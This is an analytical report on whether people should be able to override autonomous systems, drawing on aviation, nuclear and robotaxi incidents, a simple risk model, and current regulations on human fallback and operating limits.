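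Garmin Autoland was first used from start to finish in an actual emergency on 20 December 2025. According to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, a twin-engine King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. The system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew the plane there and landed it safely.

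Both pilots were conscious and could have switched Autoland off. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots chose to leave it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. Autoland is meant to be a fallback for the pilot, but on this flight the pilots were also monitoring it and were ready to take back control.

The flight therefore shows that Autoland can complete a real emergency landing, but not what would have happened if it had failed with nobody able to help. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 15 models now have the system, and *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still counts only one recorded real-world activation. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, so evidence that Autoland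 is reliable has to come almost entirely from test flights and certification.

Autoland replaces the pilot's decisions and control inputs, but it also relies on a working aircraft. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (ABC News, 2025) reports, citing Garmin's website, that the system doesn't work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, runs out of fuel or has flight controls that can't move freely.

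Autoland can land an aircraft without a pilot partly because other people have prepared so much for it. Surveyors have measured the runways and the terrain, and the aircraft carries the results in a database. Satellites give its position, and weather services report conditions at the airports. When Autoland takes over, the aircraft transmits 7700, the standard emergency code, and a synthetic voice announces its destination and landing time. Controllers can then move other aircraft out of the way, and the airport, which is fenced off from the public, can keep the runway clear.

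The broadcast announced "pilot incapacitation" although both pilots were fine, and early news reports repeated this. The mistake did no apparent harm, because controllers would have cleared the runway either way.

Autoland's task lasts much longer than a car's emergency stop, and far more of the machine has to keep working. But the task is better defined, because a suitable runway is a known safe place and people on the ground help keep it safe. The Cruise robotaxi only had to stay still, and it moved because its map and its record of the collision were both wrong. It had no equivalent of an air traffic controller, and it didn't wait the few seconds its remote staff needed to connect.

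## Should a person always be able to override the machine?

The pilots over Colorado could have switched Autoland off at any moment, and many engineers and philosophers think somebody should always have that power. The accident record supports a more limited rule, that somebody should always be able to stop an autonomous system or take it out of service. People have caused disasters as well as prevented them by steering a system themselves or switching off one of its protections. Who has the power to do those things should depend on what they can know in the moment and how much damage a mistake would do.

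### Reasons to keep a person in charge

Designers can't foresee every situation a machine will face. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, argues that people may need to override a self-driving car in bad weather, at an obstacle or in an emergency. He also argues that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control, contrary to a common assumption. A programmable thermostat, for example, automates the heating and gives the homeowner more control over the temperature. Shneiderman divides control by timescale. In aviation, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly minute by minute, and airline managers make maintenance decisions week by week. A person can therefore keep authority over a machine without being able to intervene within seconds.

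David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT and a pilot, makes the historical case for keeping people involved in *Our Robots, Ourselves*. According to a summary by Engineers Ireland, people expected submersibles, moon landers and airliners to become fully automatic, yet the most advanced versions kept a person somewhere in the network. Submersibles worked better when they had even a little communication with the people monitoring them. Apollo's astronauts, once expected to be passengers, handled the moon landings with a computer's help. Airline pilots constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers.

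Mindell predicted that cars with a person "somewhere in the network" would be more successful than fully driverless ones. Waymo's half a million rides a week are evidence against this, although his phrase could include Waymo's remote staff. His examples involve highly trained crews, so they support giving an override to a pilot much more than giving one to a taxi passenger.

A machine can also correctly follow an instruction that was wrong. Shneiderman asks whether cars should refuse to go more than 20 mph over the speed limit. He thinks this would save many lives, but it would also slow a parent rushing an injured child to hospital. Better sensors wouldn't resolve this conflict, because the car would be following its rule correctly.

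The argument from responsibility comes mainly from the debate about autonomous weapons, where "meaningful human control" is the principle that people should stay in control of lethal decisions and answer for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for it, which they also want to apply to self-driving cars:

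- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Neither condition requires an override. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough for control, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have too little information or too few options to control anything. Someone with real power over the machine may still misunderstand what it can do, and it may be unfair to blame them for the result. A designer can satisfy the tracing condition, so a metro train with nobody aboard could in principle be under meaningful human control. Their account supports an override only when the person who holds it can understand what they are doing when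 they use it.

### Better results or rightful authority

People often confuse two claims about human override. One is that a machine does less harm when a person can overrule it, a factual claim that could be settled with accident rates. The other is that a person should have authority over the machine even if the results are no better, in the same way that a patient may refuse a treatment that would have worked, or a taxi passenger may insist on getting out even when staying in the car would be safer.

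Accident rates can show how much harm the authority to override does, though they can't refute the claim about authority. Kalra and Paddock's figure for American roads comes to about 11 deaths per billion miles. One extra death per billion miles caused by an override would be equal to about 9% of the current toll. Some people might accept this to keep control, but few would accept a doubling.

People can also have authority over a machine without being able to intervene immediately. California's regulator can take every Waymo off the freeway, although nobody who works there can brake one. Someone who believes that people should have the last word still has to say which people, because the passenger, the owner, a police officer and the regulator may want different things.

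### How an override can do harm

When the machine is better at the task, a person who corrects it may make the results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When people were better than the AI, as at identifying birds in photographs, the combination tended to do better than either alone.

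A plausible explanation is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when the machine is wrong. Most of these experiments involved judgements at a desk, so they are only indirect evidence about vehicles. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) studied tasks closer to those of a pilot or plant operator. It found that more automation improved performance while the automation worked but left people less able to cope when it failed, which fits Bainbridge's argument about lost skills.

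People can also misuse an override deliberately. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The aircraft crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The crash is an argument against giving one person unchecked control, but also for having an override, because the captain had no way to take back control from outside the cockpit.

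Attackers can also use a remote override. In August 2023, somebody stopped about 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting the radio tones that order an emergency stop. The radio system could not check who was sending the tones, so a cheap transmitter was enough. The attack caused delays but no injuries. An attacker who gained control of a car's steering could do much more harm. Passwords and encryption reduce this risk, but they can also lock out a firefighter who needs to move the car.

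### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises the pilots but doesn't fly the aircraft. When two equipped aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

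BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute. Counting back from the collision, the sequence was:

1. At 50 seconds, TCAS alerted both crews to nearby traffic.
2. At 43 seconds, the Swiss controller, who had noticed the conflict too late, told the Tupolev to descend.
3. At 36 seconds, just as the Tupolev's crew pushed the nose down, its TCAS issued the instruction "climb". The Boeing's TCAS issued "descend", and its captain obeyed.
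4. At 33 seconds, the Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
5. At 29 seconds, the controller repeated his order. He also placed the other aircraft on their right, when it was on their left.
6. At 8 seconds, the Tupolev's TCAS called for a faster climb, and the co-pilot pointed this out too.
7. At about 34,900 feet, the aircraft collided. All 71 people died.

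The Tupolev's crew trusted a controller who had less information than TCAS. He was working two stations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him. He didn't know what TCAS had advised either crew, and he missed the Boeing pilots' report that they were descending.

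The Tupolev crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. It would therefore be unfair to say that the crew simply ignored the rules.

The main lesson is that TCAS advice to one aircraft depends on the other aircraft following its own. TCAS could safely tell the Boeing to descend only if the Tupolev climbed, so when the Tupolev's crew overruled its advice, the Boeing's advice became dangerous too. According to the BFU report, quoted by FlightGlobal, the system's philosophy allows only one procedure after such an instruction, which is to follow it. The BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS whatever a controller says, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. Under this rule, pilots could still override TCAS, but not merely because a controller disagreed with it.

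### The pumps at Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators cut back an automatic system that was already cooling the reactor. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, and within seconds a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, both automatically. The valve should have closed again, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

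About two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps automatically started injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and the operators concluded that there was plenty of water. They had been trained not to let the system fill completely. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, an operator shut one down and cut the other's flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Steam then formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level kept rising while the core was losing its cooling.

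In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, an average of 320 gallons a minute. At full flow, the emergency pumps could have supplied roughly three times that rate. Investigators concluded that, despite the stuck valve, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone.

Taking away the operators' controls would have prevented that mistake, but the operators also ended the leak by closing a backup valve after 2 hours and 22 minutes. By then, the top of the core was uncovered.

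The main problem for the operators at Three Mile Island was poor information. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and no instrument showed the relief valve's actual position. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake with the same kind of valve in 1977, but nobody warned the crew at Three Mile Island. A better safeguard than locking the controls would be to make operators confirm, from more than one measurement, that the core has enough water before they reduce the flow of cooling water.

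### The function that 737 MAX pilots could not overcome

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots were right to resist the machine, but they failed. A Boeing function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if the pilots corrected it, it could act again five seconds later. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

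On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times with the electric trim switches on his control column, which move the tail the other way. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker, and the aircraft dived into the sea. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the trim motor, which disabled MCAS, and flew on to Jakarta.

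When the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the pilots had more information because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. They cut the power after MCAS had acted twice, but this also disabled the motor they needed to bring the nose back up. They had to turn a wheel by hand instead, and at the aircraft's high speed, the forces on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

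Shneiderman cites the two crashes, which killed 346 people, as a warning against excessive automation, but they also show the danger of badly designed overrides. The Lion Air crew didn't know which system they were working against, and the Ethiopian crew could stop MCAS only by disabling a control they needed to recover. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event and can't overpower a pilot who pulls on the control column.

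These three cases can't show whether overrides help or harm on balance. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a crash and much less about a flight where the override worked, like the one on the day before Lion Air 610.

### A machine that overrides the pilot

The F-16 fighter has a system that takes control from its pilot for a few seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot doesn't have to act but can cancel the manoeuvre.

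Auto GCAS is designed to wait until the last instant before taking control. Fighter pilots fly low and dive on purpose, and they would want to switch off a system that kept intervening too early. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, describes a rule that the system should activate only when it has to. By that point, a pilot who was aware of the ground would normally have pulled up already, so the system seldom acts against the pilot's wishes. In one case, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed turn or similar manoeuvre. Auto GCAS began the recovery, and the student woke up and helped complete it.

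Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft after a save in July 2020, so the two counts probably come from different dates. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* also claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, which account for 75% of F-16 deaths. If both percentages are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

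These figures come from the developers, and they don't include crashes the system failed to prevent or times it activated unnecessarily. But the recorded saves are strong evidence that a machine should sometimes be able to overrule a person, because an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning.

Cancelling Auto GCAS mainly affects the pilot who cancels it, but the Tupolev crew's decision also endangered the Boeing. The Air Force has developed a related system that also prevents mid-air collisions, though it still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft when AFRL described it. Its designers will have to consider what happens to the other aircraft if one pilot cancels.

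### How much damage each override can do

Asking whether a person should have "an override" hides large differences in what can go wrong.

| Override | What it can achieve | What a mistake or an attack could do | Who could reasonably hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Halts one machine | Leaves it somewhere dangerous, such as a motorway lane | Almost anyone on board or nearby |
| Manual driving | Gets it past something it can't handle | Causes a collision | A trained person with a clear view |
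| Disabling a protection | Ends a false alarm or a faulty function | Removes the last defence, perhaps without anyone noticing | Trained staff, after checking the machine's actual state |
| Grounding a fleet | Contains a fault that every machine shares | Strands passengers and blocks roads | The company and its regulator |

A stop button is the easiest override to justify because stopping by mistake usually causes only a delay. But it shouldn't always take effect immediately, for instance when a train is on fire in a tunnel.

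Overrides that disable a protection deserve the most caution. Operators disabled the cooling at Three Mile Island, and a controller may have disabled the signalling protection before the AutoHaul collision. Requiring a second person's approval would help, but only if that person checks the facts independently.

Grounding a fleet is slow, but it can deal with mistakes that the machines don't detect, such as those Waymo's cars made in closed lanes. The order should be to finish the trip or park, because thousands of taxis stopping where they were would repeat the December 2025 gridlock on a larger scale.

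### Cars without steering wheels

Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla designed its Cybercab without them too. This is reasonable for a taxi, because passengers may be drunk, asleep, blind or too young to drive, and even a licensed driver would be taking over an unfamiliar car without warning. Giving passengers a wheel would encourage the mistaken interventions that the designers are trying to prevent.

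The passenger still has a good claim to stop the ride and get out. But a button that tells the car to pull over leaves the car to choose where. A car that has failed to detect a construction zone might also choose a bad place to stop. A button that connects the passenger to a person who can see the road would also be useful.

The case for manual controls is much stronger in a car that somebody owns. The owner may want to drive on roads outside the car's operational design domain (ODD), or get home after a sensor fails. Without a steering wheel, they would have to wait for a tow truck.

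Someone also has to move a robotaxi that has broken down, whether or not it has a steering wheel, and in San Francisco this has often been the police. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing in March 2026 that officers had to help move Waymos at four or more intersections during the blackout, sometimes by moving the cars themselves. She said they were becoming "default roadside assistance", according to Futurism. Waymo replied that first responders had asked for the ability to disengage the driving system and move its cars, and that it wanted to limit the use of this feature.

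Both sides have a point. A firefighter should be able to move a taxi immediately if it blocks the entrance to a burning building, but that power doesn't make it reasonable for a company to rely on firefighters as its recovery crew. The override also has to work when they need it, which was in doubt after the Fourth of July gridlock.

Shneiderman notes that firefighters can temporarily take control of a lift, typically with a special key. A robotaxi could have a similar key or code that allows only walking speed and records who used it. A thief who copied the key could then do little harm. A car without a steering wheel could offer the same override through a small plug-in controller.

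### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written a general duty of human oversight into Article 14 of its AI Act. The article applies to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as safety components in the management of road traffic or the electricity supply. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

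- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14's list deals with some of the failures in the accidents. It requires a stop button, but also that people understand the machine, which the Lion Air crew didn't. Stopping the machine must also leave it in a safe state, which is much harder if it can't simply switch off. Article 14 warns about relying too much on a machine but doesn't mention the danger of wrongly overruling one, as the crews did at Überlingen and Three Mile Island.

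The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

Even then, Article 14 won't apply directly to cars, trains or aircraft. The AI Act leaves these to their own safety laws, but the Commission must take the Act's oversight requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Commission could still approve a car without a steering wheel, as long as the vehicle rules require a suitable way for somebody to stop it.

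## How much human fallback can a tighter environment replace?

Controlling a machine's surroundings more tightly means a standby operator has fewer problems to rescue it from, but the operator can still make mistakes. Beyond some level of control, the operator does more harm than good, and a simple model can estimate that level. However, regulators seldom let a company choose between the two safeguards. Most require limits on where the machine operates and an automatic way to stop, and they differ mainly in whether they also require a person on call.

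### A simple model

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. It gives the rate of harmful events per 1,000 hours of operation from four quantities:

- $\lambda$ is the number of situations per 1,000 hours that are beyond the machine's abilities.
- $q$ is the chance that the machine's own fallback, such as a minimal risk manoeuvre, then fails.
- $h$ is the chance that a person rescues the machine after its fallback has failed.
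- $e$ is the number of harmful events per 1,000 hours that the person causes by intervening wrongly.

Without a person, the rate of harm is $\lambda q$. With a person, it is

$$\lambda q (1-h) + e$$

A human fallback prevents $\lambda q h$ harmful events and causes $e$, so it lowers the risk only if $\lambda q h$ is greater than $e$.

Suppose the same machine and operator work at two sites, with $q = 0.1$, $h = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$. Difficult situations arise once every 100 hours at the open site and once every 2,000 hours at the fenced site.

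| Site | Harm without a person | Harm with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Open ($\lambda = 10$) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Fenced ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.05 | 0.11 |

At the open site, the operator prevents 0.8 harmful events per 1,000 hours and causes 0.1, which reduces harm by 70%. The operator can prevent only 0.04 at the fenced site but still causes 0.1, so having an operator there more than doubles the harm. An operator reduces harm only when $\lambda$ is above $e/(qh)$, which is 1.25 here.

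In the model, the open site has a harm rate of 0.3 with the operator. Without one, it would have the same rate if $\lambda$ fell to 3, so a fence that kept out 70% of the difficult situations would replace the operator completely. A better machine, whose own fallback failed 3% of the time instead of 10%, would also bring the open site's rate down to 0.3, with no fence or operator. Something like this may have happened with Waymo's taxis on city streets.

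### Where the model misleads

The model treats $h$ as fixed, but operators lose skill when they rarely intervene. An operator who works 1,800 hours a year would need to intervene about twice a year at the open site and once in 11 years at the fenced one. Ten seconds' warning, as under UN Regulation 157, gives the operator time to respond but no practice. The loss of skill matters most at sites between the two extremes. At a site with $\lambda = 2$, an operator with $h = 0.8$ cuts harm from 0.2 to 0.14. If $h$ drops to 0.4, harm rises to 0.22 and the site would be safer without the operator.

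One event can also disable both the machine and the operator. Fog that obscures a car's cameras also blocks the view of a remote operator who relies on them. If a quarter of the machine's fallback failures also disable the operator, $h$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and harm at the open site rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A company that measured $h$ from routine requests for help would miss this, because the operator can usually see well during those requests. The model also covers only one machine at a time, so it omits cases like the San Francisco blackout, which produced more requests than Waymo's staff could answer.

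Kröger and Brettin give further reasons to doubt a high value of $h$ for remote operators. An operator may go from almost no work to a great deal, possibly handling several vehicles at once with incomplete data about each. They think mistakes are rather likely in these conditions, though experience may make them rarer.

The boundary can fail too. Suppose somebody leaves the gate of the fenced site open 5% of the time, and the site is then as difficult as the open one. Harm without an operator rises from 0.05 to 0.10. An operator on duty all the time would raise it to 0.12, but an operator on duty only while the gate is open would lower it to about 0.06. This works only if somebody knows that the gate is open. Mines do something similar when they escort an unequipped vehicle through the driverless area.

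A fence is good at excluding pedestrians and stray vehicles, which the machine might have handled anyway. The situations that remain, such as an internal wiring fault, may be ones the machine's fallback handles badly. If $q$ at the fenced site is 0.4 instead of 0.1, harm is 0.2 without an operator and 0.14 with one, so the site should keep the operator.

Finally, both $h$ and $e$ depend on the kind of override. Suppose an operator with only a stop button has $h = 0.5$ and $e = 0.01$. At the fenced site, this operator reduces harm from 0.05 to 0.035, whereas one with full control increased it. At the open site, harm is 0.51 with a stop button and 0.3 with full control. On these numbers, a tighter environment is a reason to give the operator less power, but not necessarily to remove them. This assumes all harmful events are equally bad, though an unnecessary stop is usually much less serious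 than a collision.

Nobody has published good estimates of these four numbers for a real fleet, but some of the records needed to make them should exist. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a fully automated vehicle must record when it asks a remote operator for help, what the operator sends back, when a minimal risk manoeuvre starts and when the vehicle detects that it has been in a collision. With enough of these records, an investigator could calculate what share of collisions came after remote help and what share of remote help was followed by a collision. It would still be hard to tell what would have happened if the operator had done nothing.

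### Costs the model leaves out

At the open site, the operator prevents a net 0.7 harmful events per 1,000 hours, or one for every 1,430 hours on duty. At $40 an hour, that is about $57,000 per event. At the fenced site, even an operator who never made a mistake would prevent only one event every 25,000 hours, at a cost of $1 million. Filling one post day and night takes about five full-time staff. Sharing an operator among dozens of machines makes each hour of coverage per machine much cheaper, but lowers $h$ if several machines need help at the same time.

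The cost of a fence is mostly upfront, whereas wage costs grow with every hour of operation. Fences and platform doors therefore suit a busy metro line better than a rural bus route with two services a day. Limits that exist only on paper are cheaper, but getting them approved still costs money. Bitkom, a German industry association, complains about the approvals that driverless vehicles need for each operating area. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls for simpler procedures for enlarging an existing area and for a single national office to take over the approvals.

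Tight limits also make a machine less useful, which a rate per hour doesn't measure. A taxi that stays in its depot when it snows causes no harm, but its usual passengers may drive themselves through the snow instead. A fair comparison would include their crashes, but the taxi's operator has no reason to count them.

The same applies to people the boundary keeps out. If a city closed a street to cyclists so that driverless shuttles could use it, the shuttles' safety record would improve even if a few cyclists were hurt on the busier roads they used instead.

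### What regulators require

A human fallback substitutes for environmental limits if having a person available lets the company operate more widely, and adds to them if the limits stay the same. The table compares seven sets of rules and proposals on this point.

| Rules | Required operating limits | Required human role | Required automatic fallback | Substitute or addition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
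| UN global rules on automated driving | A stated ODD | A fallback user for some systems, nobody for others | A minimal risk condition, including when a fallback user doesn't take over | Mostly an addition |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A predefined area or route, or a stated ODD for parking | None, and any operator may advise but not drive | A minimal risk manoeuvre at the edge of the ODD or after a disabling failure | Optional addition |
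| Germany's Road Traffic Act | An operating area approved by a public authority | A technical supervisor | A minimal risk condition, including when the radio link fails | Compulsory addition |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Locations and circumstances named in the authorisation | A user in charge or, for journeys without one, a licensed operator | A safe response if the user doesn't take over | Addition |
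| California | An approved ODD, which the DMV can tighten | A test driver at first, then qualified remote staff | A minimal risk condition without human help | Substitute in early testing, addition later |
| US federal proposals of 2026 | Nothing binding yet | Nothing binding yet | Nothing binding yet | Undecided |
| IMO code for autonomous ships (voluntary) | A stated operational envelope | A master, who may be ashore | A fallback state when the ship can't stay within its envelope | Addition |

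The EU's approach to automated parking comes closest to the fenced site in the model. Since 2022, the EU has let manufacturers register only 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. In March 2026, the European Commission prepared to lift that cap for self-parking cars before any other use. These cars may go no faster than 30 km/h, and nobody has to stand by to take over. However, they must avoid every collision with a person or object in their path, while vehicles in ordinary traffic have to avoid only collisions that meet certain conditions.

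For other uses, the EU gives the manufacturer some choice in how to combine environmental restrictions with human fallback. The vehicle's operating manual must list any restrictions that safety depends on, such as a dedicated lane or no driving in snow, and say whether the vehicle needs an operator. Manufacturers have little room to substitute one for the other, though. In principle, one could rely on a dedicated lane where another relies on remote advice, but the adviser can't drive, and the vehicle must still stop itself at the edge of its ODD. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't determine the combination either, because it won't apply directly to cars.

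### Germany requires a person everywhere

German law requires both a restricted environment and human supervision, so manufacturers can't choose between them. Under the Road Traffic Act, as published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, a driverless vehicle may operate only in a defined area of public road, which the vehicle's keeper proposes and the state authority must approve. The Act also requires "technical supervision" by a natural person, who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it.

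Suppose that a removal van blocks a driverless shuttle's lane, and the only way past it is across a solid line:

1. The shuttle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it puts itself into a minimal risk condition. Fischer (2025), in a presentation for the German Aerospace Center, quotes the provision that requires this.
2. The shuttle proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data about the scene.
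3. The supervisor approves a manoeuvre or, if the shuttle asks for one, suggests an alternative.
4. The shuttle checks a suggested manoeuvre and refuses it if it would endanger anyone. Otherwise, it drives past the van.

German law requires the company to keep the shuttle inside the approved area and to have a supervisor, even if the area is small and quiet. In the model's terms, the law requires a low $\lambda$ and a low $q$ as well as a person. It also keeps $e$ down by letting the shuttle refuse a dangerous suggestion from the supervisor. The shuttle can't refuse to be deactivated, but deactivation can only stop it.

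The most debatable rule in the Act requires a vehicle that loses its radio link to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, even if it is driving well. Bitkom (2021) objected to this rule when the government proposed it, and also to the requirement that the supervisor be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. The first objection has some force, because a shuttle on a clear road doesn't need advice and stopping it in a dead spot creates a new hazard. The case for the rule is that nobody can help a shuttle without a link if it gets stuck a minute later, perhaps in a worse place. A sensible compromise might let the vehicle continue to the next good stopping place, provided its ODD allows for the gap in coverage.

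Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance. When drafting it, the government suggested that a remote driver could take over an automated vehicle that had reached the edge of its operating area. The vehicle could then continue past that edge under human control, but only within an area approved for remote driving.

### California lets a driver stand in for proof

California openly sets looser limits on testing when a person is in the car to take over. A company that hasn't yet shown that its car is safe without a driver may still test it on public roads with a trained person behind the wheel. Waymo can even test this way on the freeways where the state has barred its driverless cars.

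Before moving on from each testing phase, the company has to log a minimum number of miles. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the minimum as 50,000 for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. At an average of 25 mph, 50,000 miles takes 2,000 hours. If the car caused harm at the same rate as the machine at the model's open site, it would cause an average of 0.6 harmful events in that time with a test driver and 2 without. With a test driver, the company would have about a 55% chance of finishing the first phase without any harm, even though its car would cause harm every 1,000 hours on average without one.

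A clean record with a test driver therefore shows mainly that the car and driver are safe together. To learn about the car alone, the regulator needs to know how often the driver intervened and what would probably have happened otherwise. The driverless phase is a better test because the same car would have only about a 14% chance of a clean record over 2,000 hours. However, other road users bear the risk of a failure.

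Driverless cars still need a link to remote staff. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* introduces licensing and training standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. But hiring better-qualified staff doesn't by itself give a company permission to operate in more places.

Some of the new duties involve dealing with other people rather than rescuing the car. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. When an official closes an area in an emergency, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it, according to The Robot Report. Both duties address problems San Francisco has had with robotaxis, though answering a call quickly helps only if somebody can then move the car.

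The DMV can limit the size of a fleet under the same power it used to keep Waymo off freeways. Such a limit would reduce the number of cars that can need help at once, which the model omits.

### Rules that aren't settled yet

The UN's new rules come in two parts. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN forum adopted the technical regulation on 24 June 2026, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, but each country still has to write it into its own law. According to the United Nations notice (2026), Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

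Both parts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its evidence-based case for the vehicle's safety and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the benchmark as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, but it doesn't prescribe how much safety should come from the environment and how much from a person.

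A person can nevertheless make up for something the car can't do. Under guidance the UK proposed in April 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a system with a fallback user may hand over control when a police officer gives instructions. A car without a fallback user would need another strategy, such as remote intervention. The person here makes up for a missing ability rather than a missing fence, but the effect is similar, because the car can drive where it may meet a police officer.

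Some governments want to rely less on the human fallback. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed letting the car take back full control if the user wasn't driving safely during the handover (listed by GlobalAutoRegs). If there wasn't enough time for a handover, the car would have to go to a minimal risk condition. The UK has separately suggested considering requirements for how a car should behave when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

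Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A manufacturer therefore can't pass the safety test by promising that somebody will watch the road. On some journeys, a user in charge will have to take over when requested, with enough notice. On others, a licensed operator will be responsible for dealing with problems. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

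In the United States, federal regulators have so far proposed only voluntary guidance. NHTSA opened a consultation on 31 July 2026, due to run for a year. The guidance may include chapters on remote assistance, construction zones and dealing with emergency crews. Three days earlier, Congressman Kevin Mullin had proposed binding standards to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders or driving through crime scenes, as Pho reported from San Francisco. These proposals cover both human fallback and the operating environment, but neither yet sets a balance between the two.

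Ships differ because their operators can't keep other traffic out of the ocean, although much of it is empty. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* gives the code's aim as the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The code covers these ships even when they have crew on board, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analysed an advanced draft.

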